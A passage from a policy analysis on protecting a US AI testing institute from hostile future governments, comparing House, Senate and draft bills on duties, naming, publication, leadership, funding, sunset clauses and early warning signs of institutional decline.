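A good compromise is to give the body two or three duties with deadlines and a general permission to do related work. The duties limit what a hostile director can drop, and the permission lets a friendly one respond to new problems. The committee's bill includes a general permission, but it requires the body to test models without setting how many or how often, so one test a year might be enough to comply.

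### A neutral name or one tied to a camp

Staff and the public can see what the founders wanted from a name such as "AI Safety Institute", and critics can later hold the body to it. The name can also tie the body to one political side. After the US government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025, officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk.

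However, a public body loses little by giving up its name. The British and American institutes both kept most of their technical work after they were renamed, which suggests that founders shouldn't spend much effort protecting a name in law.

A name that plainly describes the task, such as testing or measurement, is probably safest. The committee's bill would call the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although its entry for the law's table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security". All three proposals predate the government's switch to "super intelligence", so each would put "AI" or "artificial intelligence" back into the institute's name.

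### Fixed terms for leaders

A fixed term can keep an experienced leader in office through an election and make a dismissal more visible. But the evidence that fixed terms help agencies survive was weak even before the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets presidents dismiss many leaders before their terms end. A term that does prevent dismissal also protects a leader appointed by a hostile government from the government that follows. None of the three proposals includes a fixed term.

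Rules for filling vacancies would probably help more. The committee's bill gives the secretary three months to appoint the centre's first director, but sets no deadline for replacing that person. Congress could require a new appointment within, say, four months and put a career deputy in charge until then. A court might not enforce the deadline, but legislators could easily see when a secretary had missed it.

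### A duty to publish

A duty to publish lets outsiders count a public body's reports and makes it harder for officials to suppress unwelcome findings. It also carries risks in AI testing. A detailed report on how a model helped with a cyberattack could help attackers, and companies that share models voluntarily might stop if they expected embarrassing results to be published.

The committee's bill became weaker on this point as it progressed. The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) required the director to publish the standards and guidance that the centre had supported, but the 22 June version dropped that duty. Both versions let the director decide whether to publish test results, and neither allows the release of a company's information without its consent.

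The committee approved the bill on 25 June, the same month the White House reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations. The bill might not have prevented this. A determined director could have pointed out that the law left the decision to the centre, but the commerce secretary would have appointed the director.

Founders could instead require a short public summary of each test within a fixed period, with permission to withhold dangerous details and trade secrets. When the body withholds a whole report, the law could require it to tell a congressional committee why. The Great American draft partly does this by requiring regular public summaries of what auditors find, with redactions.

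### Copies in other places

A new government can close a national body but has less control over similar work by states, other countries or private organisations. California's reporting law now partly replaces the federal requirement that ended in 2025, and Australia's Climate Commission continued as a charity. But such substitutes usually lack some of the original's powers, such as access to classified information. Opponents can also use them to argue that the original is unnecessary, as they did with the OTA.

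An institution's methods are easier to copy than the institution itself. Founders can publish testing software, train staff from other governments and deposit data with universities, all within months. The committee's bill would allow information sharing and staff exchanges with similar institutes abroad, except in countries such as China that US law treats as adversaries.

State copies can last only if Congress does not override them. The Great American draft would have suspended, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. In return, state attorneys general could have chosen to receive the incident reports that developers sent to the centre, and to sue companies that broke the federal rules. The states would have had this enforcement role only while the federal law lasted.

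### What the three American proposals would fix in law

The table compares the three texts. The House column uses the 22 June version, to which the committee added the three topics mentioned above.

| Feature | House bill (H.R. 9363) | Senate bill (S. 3952) | Great American draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Centre in NIST within 60 days | Centre in NIST within 90 days | Centre in the Commerce Department within 60 days |
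| Duties | Test American and foreign models, support standards, assess trends | 17 functions, mostly guidance and testing methods | 27 duties, including licensing private auditors |
| Publication | Test results optional; yearly report to two committees | Must publish security tools and guidance, but not test results | Must publish summaries of audit findings |
| Staff | Up to 15 special hires | NIST's limit on special hires rises from 15 to 30 | No limit on special hires |
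| Leadership | First director within three months, no fixed term | No separate director required | First director within three months, no fixed term |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | No amount | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Expiry | After five years | None for the centre | After three years |
| Left to the executive | Which models to test, how often, and what to publish | Who leads the centre and which functions come first | Where in the department it sits, whether to charge fees, and which auditors to license |

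The special hires are technical experts whom the government can recruit outside normal civil service rules and pay more. The House bill's limit on them is badly drafted because it caps "personnel under this subsection" at 15, and the subsection also covers the centre's ordinary employees. The committee seems to have meant only the experts, since Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* describes the cap that way, but a hostile secretary could use the literal reading to keep the whole centre tiny.

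Roll Call also reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the authorisation from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want to risk the bill's progress.

Transformer attributes the lower figure to a procedural rule that kept the bill from authorising more than the $20 million ceiling set by House appropriators. It also reports that larger amounts were never formally introduced, but the committee's record lists Obernolte's amendment as withdrawn. Congress could pass the bill and still appropriate only $10 million a year.

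None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026:

- The House bill had not reached a floor vote by mid-July, according to the bill tracker PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, and there is no sign of one since.
- The Senate bill went to the Senate commerce committee in February, and no later action is publicly known.
- Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the Great American draft by July, although they were trying to pass parts of it as separate bills.

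Any bill that has not passed dies when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Hagen (2026) reported in *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck* that on 25 November Congress had three weeks of work left and its first priority was funding the government. Supporters will probably have to start again in the new Congress, where they may find more organised help. In November, 26 representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.

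If the House bill had been law in early 2026, the commerce secretary could not legally have closed the institute without Congress, and would have had to continue some testing of American models. The bill also requires the White House to include the centre's director whenever it brings agencies together on AI policy, which might have given the institute more influence over the export controls on Anthropic. The bill would have done little about the removed website pages or the changes of director. It also doesn't require the secretary to transfer the existing institute's staff to the new centre, though that would be the obvious way to set it up.

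### The case against insulation

Protecting a body from later governments also limits what later voters can change. Founders in a policy window are often responding to a crisis, and their judgement may be worse than that of a calmer government later. In the United States, 41 senators can block most bills and so keep a body that a newly elected majority wants to abolish. This makes it less convincing to defend protection on the grounds that Congress can repeal any statute and that protection only means more people must agree before a body closes.

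The objection is most serious for bodies that can punish people, because voters need a way to change how a regulator uses fines or bans. An office that only tests and reports does less harm if it outlives its political support, and the House bill gives its centre no power to make or enforce rules.

Insulation can also preserve mistakes, which are likely when founders work quickly in a fast-changing field. The Great American draft defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations that Biden's order used in 2023. The House bill instead requires the director to publish a definition of the systems the centre must cover within 180 days and to update it when appropriate. This approach is more adaptable, but a hostile director could choose a definition that covers almost nothing. Requiring public reasons for each change would make such abuse easier to detect but wouldn't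 prevent it.

Presidents reasonably complain that insulated agencies make government harder to direct, as Truman came to think about transport policy. Founders can address much of this complaint by insulating less of the agency. A later president could choose its leader and set its priorities, while the law guaranteed a minimum amount of testing and the right to report the results.

Strong legal protection may attract attacks, though the CFPB's powers may better explain the hostility it faced. Its opponents went to the Supreme Court to challenge its director's protection from dismissal and its separate funding, and won only on the first. The US AI institute had no legal protection and survived by accepting a new mission. But the CFPB could take legal action against banks, whereas the institute had no power over AI companies.

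Congress often responds to the first two objections with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. This shifts the burden of finding a majority from the body's opponents to its defenders. A 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks shows the danger. Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill then extended it only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). The same bill had to extend the Technology Modernization Fund, the source of the US institute's $10 million loan.

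The date of a sunset matters a great deal. If the Great American draft became law this month, its centre would lose its statutory basis in December 2029, during the next president's first year in office. A hostile president would only need to persuade enough legislators not to renew it. The House bill's sunset would fall in December 2031, which gives the centre more time to build a record. The Commerce Department could keep either centre open after the sunset, but the centre would then depend on the department's decision, as the institute does now.

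A mandatory review is less dangerous than an expiry date because the body continues unless Congress decides otherwise. The Senate bill uses both for a separate testing programme, which would be evaluated three years after it starts and expire seven years after the law passes. The House bill's study of moving the centre is optional, so it provides no real check.

For a small body without regulatory powers, the best compromise is probably an independent review in its third or fourth year, with no automatic expiry. Legislators often ignore reviews, but Congress could partly address this by requiring its committees to hold a hearing on the findings. The case for making a regulator with strong powers permanent is weaker, and an automatic expiry in the middle of a presidential term may be justified.

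### Early signs that a design is failing

Founders usually notice a formal closure too late to stop it. The signs in the table tend to appear earlier, but each can have a harmless explanation.

| Early sign | What it may mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The top post stays vacant for months | The government doesn't want a leader who could defend the work | Low pay or slow security checks |
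| New reports cover only subjects that suit the government | The body is losing its independence | Those subjects are the most urgent |
| Agreements or staff numbers disappear from public view | Officials want later changes to go unnoticed | Security concerns |
| Other agencies get the new work in the body's field | The body is drifting towards irrelevance | The work needs classified access |
| Duties grow but the budget doesn't | Opponents will be able to point to poor results | A temporary delay in funding |
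| A codification bill passes a committee and then stalls | Many legislators support the body, but few will spend time on it | A crowded calendar |

The US institute showed nearly all of these signs in 2026, although it was still testing models. One sign alone is weak evidence, but several within a year suggest that founders should stop relying on the original design.

At that point, founders can still ask friendly legislators to request an audit or to add a dated duty to the next defence bill. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes legislators planning this kind of fix after a contracting failure in 2025 affected the government's main system for tracking software flaws. Founders should also get testing methods and past results published while the people who understand them still work there.
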